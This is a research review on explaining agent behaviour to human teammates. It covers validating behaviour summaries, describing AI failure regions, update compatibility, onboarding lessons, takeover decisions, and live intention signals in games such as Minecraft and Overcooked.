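According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), summaries that group an agent's behaviour into a few general patterns typically lack a formal check of how closely they match its real decisions. When a sentence has a condition and an action, a designer can do such a check by counting:

1. Split the summary into single claims. Rewrite or delete any that no recording could contradict, such as "makes informed decisions".
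2. Define the terms so that a program can find them in the data. "Heavy" might mean over 20 kg, and "red" a charge below 15%. Use the original data instead of the captions, which may have left something out.
3. Find every case that meets the condition, in runs that the language model did not see when it wrote the summary.
4. Count how often the agent did what the sentence predicts.
5. Look for something that the failures have in common. This may be a missing exception.
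6. Count the situations that no sentence covers, and decide whether the collaborator needs to know about them.

Suppose a robot carried a heavy load in 66 of 200 recorded rounds, and the draft sentence is "With a heavy load, the robot takes the south corridor." The robot went south in 60 of the 66 rounds, so the sentence is right 91% of the time. In the other six, the battery light was red, and it was never red when the robot went south. Adding "unless the battery light is red" makes the sentence fit all 66 rounds. The summary needs another sentence for the 134 rounds with light loads.

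Six cases are not much evidence for the exception. Even if the robot ignored a red light 39% of the time, it would still have a 5% chance of going north in all six. The designer should run the simulator with heavy loads and a low battery until she has more examples. This also tests the exception on new data, which is necessary because she found it by looking at the failures.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, automate much of this process. Their system groups similar situations, uses a fixed template to describe them in sentences, and turns the sentences into rules for choosing an action. It then measures how many recorded situations the rules fail to cover, how often the same condition appears under different actions, and how often the rules give the same action as the agent. The researchers also tried using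 language models to write the sentences, but the models left out some information.

More precise wording made the rules more accurate. When each measurement could only be "low" or "high", the rules matched the agent's action in 75% of recorded situations, averaged over four tasks. With five levels, from "very low" to "very high", they matched it in 80%, but the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 20. Some of the resulting sentences are hard to read. One about tilting a phone-mast antenna joins five conditions with "and", then adds alternatives with "or".

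Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the task in place of the agent, which can reveal errors that counting matching actions does not. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the rules matched the agent's action about 73% of the time, but their average score was only 17% of the highest score. One wrong action changes all the situations that follow, so a summary can be right about most single steps and still give a poor idea of how a run will end.

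Recorded runs can't settle why an agent acts as it does. If heavy loads always go to distant wards, the robot may be choosing its corridor by distance, not weight. The designer can find out by simulating the same trip twice and changing only the load. If she can't, she should leave out "because" and describe only what the robot does.

Once a sentence has passed these checks, the cases that support it can also illustrate it. The 2025 paper on SySLLM proposes pairing each pattern in the text with recordings of it, though the researchers have not yet tested this. One clip could show the supply robot going south with a heavy load, and another could show it going north with the same load and a red light. The medic could then read the rule and see what the red light looks like.

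## Telling people where the agent fails and when to take over

A summary can correctly describe what an agent usually does and still leave out the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones where a collaborator has to check a result or step in. Most research on telling people about failures concerns AI systems that give advice on one case at a time, which a person then accepts or overrides. Few researchers have studied taking over from an agent mid-task, which is harder because the decision also depends on what the agent would do next.

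### Failures that people can learn

An AI system's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which boundaries people can learn from experience. In their game, a worker inspects boxes on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin, which labels each box as defective or not. The worker can accept the label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a button that computes the right answer but earns nothing. The true answers are random, so workers can't learn to judge the boxes themselves and can make money only by learning when Marvin fails.

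In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to override it on those too, the worker made a mistake on another small red circle, and only then realised that colour made no difference. Most of the worker's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. A single sentence at the start, saying that Marvin was wrong about small circles, could have prevented many of them, though the study did not test this.

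Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the boxes had more visible features, because they had to consider more possible patterns of failure.

The boundary was also easier to learn when Marvin failed consistently. In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every box that fitted a certain description and on no others. When it failed on only 85% or 70% of those boxes, workers found the boundary harder to learn, but the share choosing correctly still rose during the game. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the boxes outside the description, that share stayed close to half. The payoffs probably contributed to this, because accepting Marvin's label on a box outside the description now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, instead of 4, so even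 a worker who knew the boundary had little to gain from it.

Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. This may also have removed some people who tried to learn the boundary and couldn't.

Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its failures are easier to learn. A summary writer usually has to work with the model as it is, but the same results suggest describing a few clear-cut failures before any that are hard to recognise.

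### When a better AI makes the team worse

When developers update an AI system, what a person has learned about its failures can become wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she follows its advice on some of the patients it gets wrong.

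The box game shows how costly this can be. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 boxes in every 100, and a worker knows exactly which ones. She accepts those 80 labels and earns 320 cents. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, but the 15 remaining errors all fall on boxes it used to get right. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Once she learns the new boundary, she will earn 340 cents per 100 boxes, only 20 more than before the update. If she follows the old rule for 100 boxes, she will need another 1,500 under the new one to make up the 300 cents she lost.

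In the experiment, workers played 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they earned less than people whose Marvin had never changed.

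Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility ranged from 76% down to 40%, with the lowest figure for a model that predicted hospital deaths.

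Developers can reduce this problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training. The program minimises L + λD, where L is the usual measure of error, D counts error only on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that this lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility with the old version. Up to a point, they can increase compatibility with very little loss of accuracy.

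If developers don't do this, someone has to tell users what has changed, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends. Running both versions of the AI on the same cases, as a disagreement summary does with two agents, will reveal the new errors. The most urgent errors to report are those in cases where, according to the old summary, people should trust the AI.

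### Describing the weak groups

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested what happens when people read about an AI system's failures. A *behaviour description* is a statement of how well or badly a system does on a named kind of case, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails. Developers often know about such failures but can't easily fix them, because a fix may require expensive new data or cause errors elsewhere.

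The experiment had 225 participants and three classification tasks. For each task, some people worked without AI, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers with descriptions of the AI's behaviour. Everyone classified 30 cases. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 cases in the main group, and on 40% and 20% of the cases in two groups of five where it was weak. The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance to control these figures exactly. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate overall.

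| Task | Weak group, AI 40% right | Weak group, AI 20% right | Overall accuracy with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without AI |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren | Two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than without AI |

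Accuracy rose in two tasks, but the only significant overall differences were between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had no AI. People with descriptions did not do significantly better overall, in any task, than people who saw only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time on the satellite images, so an AI that was right on 73% of the cases could not help them much.

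Cabrera and colleagues found that descriptions could help in two ways, one of which was getting people to correct the AI's errors. The clearest example is woodpeckers. People identified them significantly less accurately with the AI's answers than without them, and descriptions removed this harm. People who also had descriptions did significantly better than those who had the AI's answers alone, but only on this group of birds.

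The descriptions' other effect was to increase people's reliance on the AI in cases without a warning. The AI may have seemed more dependable elsewhere once people knew where it failed. This effect was the more consistent of the two across the tasks, but the paper reports no significant difference on the main group between people with and without descriptions. If the list of weak groups is incomplete, people may also trust the AI more on failures that nobody has found yet.

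Descriptions made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again.

The participants saw each description next to the case it applied to. After a briefing, they would have had to remember the description and work out for themselves that a bird belonged to a weak group. The results therefore show the effect of having the information at the right moment, which is probably larger than the effect of recalling it.

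Cabrera and colleagues followed three rules in writing their descriptions, which they took from earlier research:

- **Actionable:** the description helps a person decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead.
- **Simple:** it is short and easy to remember.
- **Significant:** it covers a failure that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

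The hotel reviews show how hard the first rule is to satisfy. Descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on either weak group of reviews, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still couldn't tell whether a review was fake. Since there were only two possible answers, choosing the opposite of the AI's would have been right on seven of the ten weak cases. Telling people this in the description might have worked better than giving only the AI's accuracy.

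### What an override is worth

How much a behaviour description helps depends on how good the person is at the cases it covers. In the experiment's 30 cases, the AI is right on 19 of the 20 in the main group, 2 of the 5 in one weak group, and 1 of the 5 in the other. A person who always follows it gets 22 right. If she instead overrides it on the ten weak cases and is right on 80% of them, she gets 19 + 8 = 27 right. If she is right on only 50% of them, she gets 19 + 5 = 24.

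These figures assume she recognises the weak cases perfectly. A vague description, such as "the AI has trouble with similar-looking birds", might lead her to override the AI on five of the main cases as well. The table shows the average number she would get right, assuming she is equally good at all the cases.

| What she does | If she is right 80% of the time | If she is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
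| Follows the AI on all 30 cases | 22 | 22 |
| Overrides it on the 10 weak cases | 27 | 24 |
| Overrides it on the 10 weak cases and 5 main cases | 26.25 | 21.75 |
| Ignores it on all 30 cases | 24 | 15 |

With the vague description, the more skilled person loses less than one case, while the other person loses more than two and ends up slightly worse off than if she had never heard of the AI's failures.

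Overriding the AI on all ten weak cases helps only if the user gets more than three of them right. Someone who is right 35% of the time should override the AI only on the group where it is right 20% of the time, and follow it on the other group. A description should therefore compare the AI with the person who will use it, as the training materials for pathologists did.

### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

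People can learn what kinds of cases an AI is weak on by working through examples and drawing the lesson themselves, instead of reading it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with questions about short passages from Wikipedia. Their simulated AI covered 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and was always right on some and always wrong on the others.

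The program that chose the examples assumed that a viewer would follow them in similar cases and keep her old habits in all others. It repeatedly added whichever example would prevent the most errors by this viewer. Participants answered nine of these examples. After each one, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, looked at two related cases and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They then got 15 new questions and chose whether to answer each one themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first.

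The 50 people who received the lessons scored 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for the 50 who received none. The untaught group had an advantage, though, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right lessons. Others generalised too far, concluding, for instance, that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about musicians. Those who got the lessons right scored 62.8%, and the others 53.5%. Participants weren't assigned to these two groups, so some of the difference may reflect ability.

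Even the people with the right lessons often failed to apply them, although they had their rules on screen the whole time. The AI could answer 7 of the 15 questions (47%). It got about 53% of the questions these people handed to it right, barely better than if they had chosen at random. Their advantage came mainly from the questions they answered themselves.

Since half the participants had drawn the wrong lesson, the next step was to write the lesson for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this as follows:

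1. Record how people answer by themselves and when they rely on the AI.
2. Find groups of similar cases where people would do better if they changed their habits, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it.
3. Give a language model 15 cases from the group and five from outside it, and ask for a description that separates them.
4. Look for a case outside the group that fits the description and one inside that doesn't. Show the model both, ask for a better description and repeat.

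The model first described one group of road images as showing a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. After it was given images of busy streets from outside the group, it added that the highway was uncongested.

In the main test, which measured joint results and not just understanding, people looked for traffic lights in blurred images. Each lesson covered one group of cases. People first judged an image and got feedback, then read the rule and looked at more examples. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. People who received the lessons were right 82.6% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 77.2% for those who had the AI but no lessons (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple comparisons). People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, so the lessons took the team from slightly worse than either partner to better than both.

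The same method had no effect on multiple-choice questions that people answered with help from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. People working alone got only 53% right, so they often didn't know the right answer when the model was wrong. The model's explanations also sometimes included signs of uncertainty, which already warned people. Showing each rule during the task instead of teaching it beforehand didn't significantly help in either test.

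Everyone in these tests, with or without lessons, first saw a "human-AI card" listing the AI's purpose, training data and accuracy, so the results show only what lessons add to such a card. Part of the traffic-light card was hard to use. It gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for images with one to four, but a person who is trying to find out whether there is a traffic light can't tell which figure applies. The card's figure for images with no cars was easier to use.

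Feedback may be an important part of these lessons. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, found that teams tended to beat the better partner working alone when people received both explanations and feedback on their answers, but tended to do worse than that partner when people received explanations without feedback. These are associations across studies, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

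### Which failures are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) investigates why lessons about the language model's errors had failed. It uses two measures to decide whether a group of cases is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. High coverage means the lesson could prevent many errors, and a high error ratio means people who follow it won't often reject a right answer.

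The AI in the 30-case example makes eight errors. One weak group contains three of them, for a coverage of 3/8 (37.5%) and an error ratio of 3/2 (1.5). The other contains four, for a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 4. Two short descriptions therefore cover seven of the eight errors.

Patterns of frequent failure can be harder to find in real language models. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%, so a user who knew to expect errors on that skill would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Both models are now old, and as models improve, designers may have to accept lower error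 ratios to find anything to warn about.

Existing programs were also unreliable at finding the known weak skills. Mozannar and colleagues' method did not recover them accurately, while one that gave a language model the incorrect answers and asked what they had in common came closer. If a program describes the wrong group, teaching people that description well can only make them better at applying a false rule.

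In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching made people better at predicting when the model would fail, but they did not find a similar gain in the accuracy of the team's answers. A person can know that the model is bad at a kind of problem and still be unable to solve it herself. Knowing this still helps if she can ask a colleague, use a calculator or leave the question unanswered, but an experiment that requires an answer doesn't measure that benefit.

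### Deciding when to take over

Overriding advice on a bird replaces one answer, but a person who takes over from a robot or a car replaces a series of actions and then usually hands control back. Menkes and colleagues model this by adding two quantities to the usual Markov decision process. The *takeover cost*, c, is what the team loses each time the person steps in. The *takeover horizon*, h, is the number of steps for which she then stays in control. A takeover is worthwhile if her actions over those h steps, and the situation in which she leaves the agent, improve the team's total reward by more than c.

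Suppose the operator of the rescue robot can steer it by remote control. Each takeover lasts ten minutes and carries a 5-point penalty because it interrupts her own work. Compared with the robot, she gains 2 points a minute in rubble and loses half a point a minute on clear floors. If k of the ten minutes are in rubble, the net gain is 2k − 0.5 × (10 − k) − 5 = 2.5k − 10, so she should take over only if more than four of the ten minutes will be in rubble.

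So besides knowing that the robot is weak in rubble, she has to know how much better she would do and whether the robot is about to leave the rubble anyway. If she takes over for a two-minute patch, the team loses 5 points, even though she is right that the robot handles rubble badly.

A program could calculate the best moments to take over if it were given both policies, the cost and the horizon. The person doesn't know the agent's policy, so Menkes and colleagues give her a summary of the agent's recorded runs. They point out that the summary doesn't have to cover everything. For example, a car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road is behaving oddly, but nobody needs to intervene.

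### Choosing clips for someone who may take over

Menkes and colleagues propose three scores for judging a candidate summary, each using runs that the summary doesn't contain:

- **Uncertainty.** Train several networks to estimate the agent's Q-values from the summary alone, and several more from all the recorded runs. Divide the variance of the first set's estimates by that of the second. A low average means that the summary leaves little doubt about how well the agent will do, especially in complicated situations.
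- **Q-value error.** Use the same networks, but measure the squared difference between the average estimates of the two sets. Lower is better.
- **Policy likelihood.** Train a program to predict the agent's actions from the summary, then average the logarithm of the probability it gives to each action the agent really took. Higher is better. If the program gives the right action a probability of 90%, the logarithm is −0.1, but at 10% it is −2.3, so confident mistakes count heavily.

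The policy-likelihood score gives a wrong prediction on an empty road the same weight as one just before a crash, although the paper argues that the empty road doesn't matter.

There are too many possible sets of runs to compare them all when looking for the best summary. Even with only 100 recorded runs, about 75 million sets of five can be made. Menkes and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets and scores them. It keeps some of the best, creates new sets by mixing runs from two good ones, adds some entirely new sets, and repeats the process.

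In a pilot study, people saw a summary of a driving agent and then had to pick out the same agent from several with very different policies. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. Someone who will have to take over needs to see collisions, but also needs to know how often they happen and what leads up to them.

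The main study tested only the policy-likelihood score. The researchers built a car that drove well in three of four lanes but was deliberately flawed in the left lane, where it followed a crude policy that relied on a single action, either speeding up or slowing down. The 160 participants watched a summary with either a high or a low score. Each summary had five episodes, because people in the pilot had found seven too long. Participants then answered ten questions, each showing two driving scenes that paused partway, and chose the scene in which they would take control. Five of the questions had a correct answer, because the car was about to drive badly in one of the scenes. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on these five (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that they should intervene in the left lane.

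This is evidence that a better summary can teach people where a car needs help, but the study compared it only with a worse summary, not with no summary or with another method of choosing clips. The paused scenes also made the decision easier. Participants knew that they had to take over in one of the two, so they did not have to decide whether to intervene, and there was no penalty for unnecessary takeovers. A real driver would have to notice the problem in moving traffic, with enough time left to act.

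Viewers might have learned about the flaw just as well from a short sentence: "In the left lane, this car doesn't adjust its speed to the traffic, so take over before it moves there." This warning is actionable, simple and significant, and viewers don't have to find the pattern in five episodes. For the rescue robot, the warning would need to include the horizon: "Take the controls if the rubble ahead will last more than four minutes, and otherwise let the robot cross it." The study did not compare its clips with such a written warning.

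## Briefing before the work, practice, and signals during it

The operator of the rescue robot can learn what it does by reading a warning or watching clips before a mission, by practising with it, or by following live signals that show what it is doing or about to do. Each method takes time at a different point.

Reading the summary takes the medic 12 minutes, while working out for herself what sends the supply robot south adds 9.6 minutes over eight rounds. Learning on the job takes less extra time only because she delivers supplies during those rounds. Eight training rounds without supplies would take almost an hour. If the robot had a light showing which corridor it was about to take, and checking it took her six seconds each round, the checks would take less time in total than the summary for the first 120 rounds and more after that.

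Some drawbacks are harder to measure in minutes. People forget what they read, and practice covers only the situations that come up. A live signal takes some of the person's attention away from the work, and it can come too late. If the light comes on only after the robot has reached the corridor, the medic has already chosen her own route.

### Reading about an agent before flying with it

No published study appears to have given people selected clips, or text a language model wrote from recordings, and then measured how well they worked with the agent. The closest is the aircraft experiment by Bowers and colleagues, in which a written briefing changed people's strategies but not their average scores.

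Each of the 60 participants flew one aircraft while the agent flew another, in four four-minute rounds. The team searched a map for targets and earned extra points for identifying the weapons of hostile ones, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The agent normally flew to the nearest target, but the participant could tell it what to look for and where, or steer it directly. The agent's aircraft could take more damage than the participant's, so it made sense to send the agent to the dangerous targets.

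One group read a six-page document about the agent's route planning, decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another had a practice round with the agent, and a control group learned only how to command it. The group that read the document adopted sophisticated strategies fastest, but flew too cautiously to score high.

Caution could lower a team's score. A team earned 70 points for each remaining health point and 15 for each second left on the clock. Finishing a minute early was worth 900 points, more than the 700 for keeping all ten of an aircraft's health points. The document may have made people more aware of the danger than of the clock. People who had practised took more risks and tried more ways of controlling the agent. They worked out much of the same information by watching it, though they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes.

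In interviews, 23 participants said it was useful to know how the agent made decisions, especially how it chose targets and routes, because they could then anticipate what it would do. Thirteen mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the formulas behind its automatic mode too complex to use during play. For example, under one formula, the agent concentrated on a quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unknown targets than any other quarter, a difference few people could count while flying.

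Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination. Their document was longer and more technical than most strategy summaries, so a shorter one might have worked better or worse.

### Phrases and decision trees in Minecraft

More is known about live signals, because several experiments have measured how well teams do with them. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had participants build a house from 89 objects in the video game Minecraft. A robot character gathered wood and stone, made tools and planks, and put what it could spare in a shared chest. It chose its actions with small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes, and switched to a new tree as the house progressed.

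The researchers compared two displays. One showed a short phrase for the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The other showed the whole decision tree, with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and ten minutes with neither. Every two minutes, the game stopped and they answered questions about all three levels of situation awareness. The displays didn't affect what people perceived, probably because they could always see the game from the robot's point of view as well as the person's. Both displays helped people understand how the robot made decisions, and the tree helped more. Only the tree made people significantly better at predicting what the robot would do. It had an advantage because some questions were about what the robot would do if conditions changed, which the tree shows directly.

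In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house. Each built it once alone and then three times with the robot, once each with phrases, the tree and no display, in random order. They believed they were working with three different robots. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how long they took to build the house alone, although even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

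In the second experiment, novices finished significantly faster with phrases than with the tree or no display. The tree, which had taught people the most in the first experiment, gave novices no advantage over having no display. Experts were slower with the displays than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing than when it showed only how the robot chose its own actions.

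Participants nevertheless rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already expected roughly what this cooperative robot did, so the displays mainly distracted them. The groups were small, and the researchers decided to divide participants into experts and novices only after looking at the data, so the difference between the two groups needs confirming.

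Everyone in the second experiment also knew beforehand all the actions the robot could take, that it would not help with the building itself, and that it would leave spare materials in the chest. The results therefore show what live signals add to a short briefing, but not how much the briefing itself helped, because everyone had it.

### Seeing the next three actions in Overcooked

Many other experiments on teamwork with agents use Overcooked, a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. In the usual version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both get the same reward for each soup. The cooks cannot stand on the same square, and if both try to move onto one at once, neither moves. They have to divide the work and keep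 out of each other's way, often without being able to talk.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate program in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* to predict an agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game. The program learned from recordings of the agent playing with other agents, so it needed no access to the agent's policy. It drew its predictions as arrows and icons on the game's kitchen floor.

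The 87 participants saw either these predictions, random ones or none. Each participant played ten 80-second games, one with each of two agents in five different kitchens. One agent had trained only with copies of itself and was skilled but inconsiderate. The other had trained with a range of partners and was more cooperative. The table shows how often the trained program's predictions were correct with human partners, and whether they raised scores compared with no predictions.

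| Kitchen | What the team has to deal with | Correct, self-trained agent | Correct, cooperative agent | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Very little space | 82% | 87% | Yes |
| Double Rings | Choosing both routes and tasks | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | Easier coordination, but costlier collisions | 66% | 77% | Yes |
| Matrix | Several reasonable ways to work together | 60% | 77% | Yes |
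| Clear Division | An obvious way to divide the work | 78% | 83% | No |

Random predictions did not improve scores, so the benefit came from the information and not from having arrows on the screen. More accurate predictions were not always more useful. Predictions helped in the Matrix kitchen, where only 60% were correct for one agent, but not in Clear Division, where about 80% were. In Clear Division, one cook can fill the pots while the other serves, so their paths hardly cross, and most teams worked this way without help. Predictions would not help the medic who should go south in every round either, because knowing the robot's route would not change what she does.

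The games ran at five steps a second, so three actions cover only 0.6 seconds. That can be enough time to step aside, and the direction of the arrows often shows which of two routes the agent has chosen. A briefing could not include the agent's route, because it depends partly on where the person is standing.

But a briefing could describe how the two agents differ. In one recorded situation, the cooperative agent took the upper route while the self-trained agent took the lower one, even though the player was standing in its way. A person who had read "this agent does not go round you" would know to move. Wang and colleagues did not test such a warning, so it is unclear how much of the benefit one could have provided.

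People who saw the trained predictions felt better able to anticipate their partner. In four kitchens, they scored higher than people without predictions, but they did not rate the cooperation as significantly more efficient. People who saw random predictions still tended to rate the predictor 3 or 4 out of 7, since nobody had told them it was random.

### Announcements that the agent drops

Signals in words gave less encouraging results in the same game. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used an agent with two layers. The upper layer picks one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and the lower layer carries it out. The subtasks already have names people understand, so the system could turn each choice into a message, such as "Now I'll" followed by the subtask.

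Eight graduate students first tried a version with continuous messages and found it overwhelming, because the agent kept changing its choice. The final version sent a message only when the person was in the agent's way, or when the agent was taking an essential step, had walked far or had switched subtasks. Messages were at least six seconds apart.

Thirty-eight people then played four 80-second games each, all in the same kitchen. Fourteen got no messages, 14 saw them as text at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard them in a synthetic voice. People without messages scored 125 points on average, and the other two groups combined averaged 114 (p = 0.14). People with messages improved by 9.3 points per game, and those without improved by 4.6 (p = 0.09). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the study could reliably detect only large effects.

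Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that messages may help people adapt to an agent faster. But the people with messages may have improved faster only because they started lower, either by chance or because the messages distracted them at first. If the scores are averages over the four games, straight lines with these averages and slopes rise from about 100 to 128 points with messages, and from about 118 to 132 without.

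The clearest result concerned people's bond with the agent, which they rated from 1 to 7. Those who heard the voice rated it 3.2, compared with 4.3 for those who read the messages and 4.7 for those who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha blame the agent's lack of commitment. Its upper layer chose a subtask again at every step, ten times a second, so a message described only the agent's choice at that moment. One participant complained that the agent would repeatedly announce one thing and then do another.

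That participant was reading the messages, so the problem also occurred with text. But text was easy to miss, and another reader noticed the messages only in the last game. Listeners could hardly avoid hearing each promise, so they noticed when the agent broke it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Only ten people heard the voice, and its quality varied with their browser and operating system, which could also have affected the ratings.

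### Why the signals worked in some cases

These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can only suggest reasons for the results. One possible reason is how long a signal stayed true. In Minecraft, the robot finished each action before choosing another, so "Chop Birch Wood" stayed true until it had chopped the wood. Wang and colleagues' arrows covered only the next 0.6 seconds, and new ones soon replaced any that were wrong.

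Fernandes and Sardinha's written messages stayed on screen for four seconds, or 40 steps of the game. An agent with even a 2% chance of dropping its subtask at each step would keep it for all four seconds only 45% of the time. A designer can calculate the same figure from recordings of a real agent before deciding what the agent should announce. An agent that usually drops its plans within a second should either announce less or commit to its plans for longer.

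The content of the signals also differed. A player who sees an arrow pointing left knows which square to leave free. She may learn little from "I'm going to pick up an onion" if the agent is already walking towards the onions, and she still doesn't know which way it will go round the counter. Participants wanted to know more than the next subtask. One said that ideal cooperation would mean dividing the tasks, and pointed out that the agent could only guess what the person wanted. If that participant had known that the agent would fill the pots for the next 20 seconds, they could have planned to serve the soup.

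Following a signal also takes attention. The arrows appeared in the kitchen, where players were already looking, while the text appeared at the edge of the screen and the Minecraft tree took up a separate panel. Wang and colleagues ran the game at five steps a second, half the speed that Fernandes and Sardinha used, to give people more time to play. A message that is useful at that speed may be a nuisance when the game runs faster.

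Experience probably matters too, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Participants in Fernandes and Sardinha's study rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so they may have resembled the Minecraft experts, who did worse with displays. But skill at a game is different from experience with a particular agent, and a skilled player who meets an inconsiderate partner for the first time may still need to see where it is going. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an earlier study in which people preferred an AI teammate that communicated without being asked, but found too much communication distracting, especially once the team had settled into a routine. Signals that become less frequent over time might suit both new and experienced partners, though none of the three experiments tried this.

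### Practice and what people learn from it

Practice lets a person try things and see how the agent responds, so she can explore questions that the writer of a briefing didn't think of. Twenty-one chess players did this in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), each sharing the white pieces with an AI partner. On every turn, the player chose whether to name the type of piece for the AI to move or to move a piece of the type the AI named. The AI played like an intermediate club player and made human-like mistakes, but the players did not know how strong it was.

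Some players used turns with an obvious best move to test the AI. When a piece was under attack, one player let the AI choose which piece to move, "to see if it knows to move" the attacked piece away. Other players judged the AI by a few bad moves. One began limiting the AI's options after an early move lost a knight, and another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. A briefing on the AI's strength and its human-like mistakes might have prevented some of this, but Nargund and colleagues did not try one.

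The players had 20 turns of practice before the full game, which is not many for judging how often a partner makes mistakes. A partner that blunders once in 20 turns on average has a 36% chance of making no blunders during practice, and the player may then trust it too much. If it blunders twice, the player may trust it too little. Designers can make practice more informative by choosing the situations in advance. The rescue robot's operator could practise with one cracked corridor that the robot will enter and one that it will avoid.

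Another method is for the person and the agent to swap roles, which trainers of human teams call cross-training. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, tried it on a task in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people prefer to place all the screws first, while others want the robot to drill each one before they place the next. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a plan that its partner did not prefer.

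The training took place in a virtual environment and repeated the following steps:

1. The person places the screws and the robot drills. The robot records what the person does in each situation and updates its estimates of what they will do next.
2. They swap. The person drills as they would like the robot to, and the robot adds a reward to each action it sees the person take.
3. The robot calculates a new policy from the updated estimates and rewards.

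Some of the 36 participants were in a comparison group, which trained the robot by rating each of its actions as good, neutral or bad. The cross-trained teams did better in the real task afterwards. The person and the robot spent 71% more time moving at the same time, and the person spent 41% less time waiting. The cross-trained participants also trusted the robot more. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a longer version of the work, also reports significant improvements in team performance.

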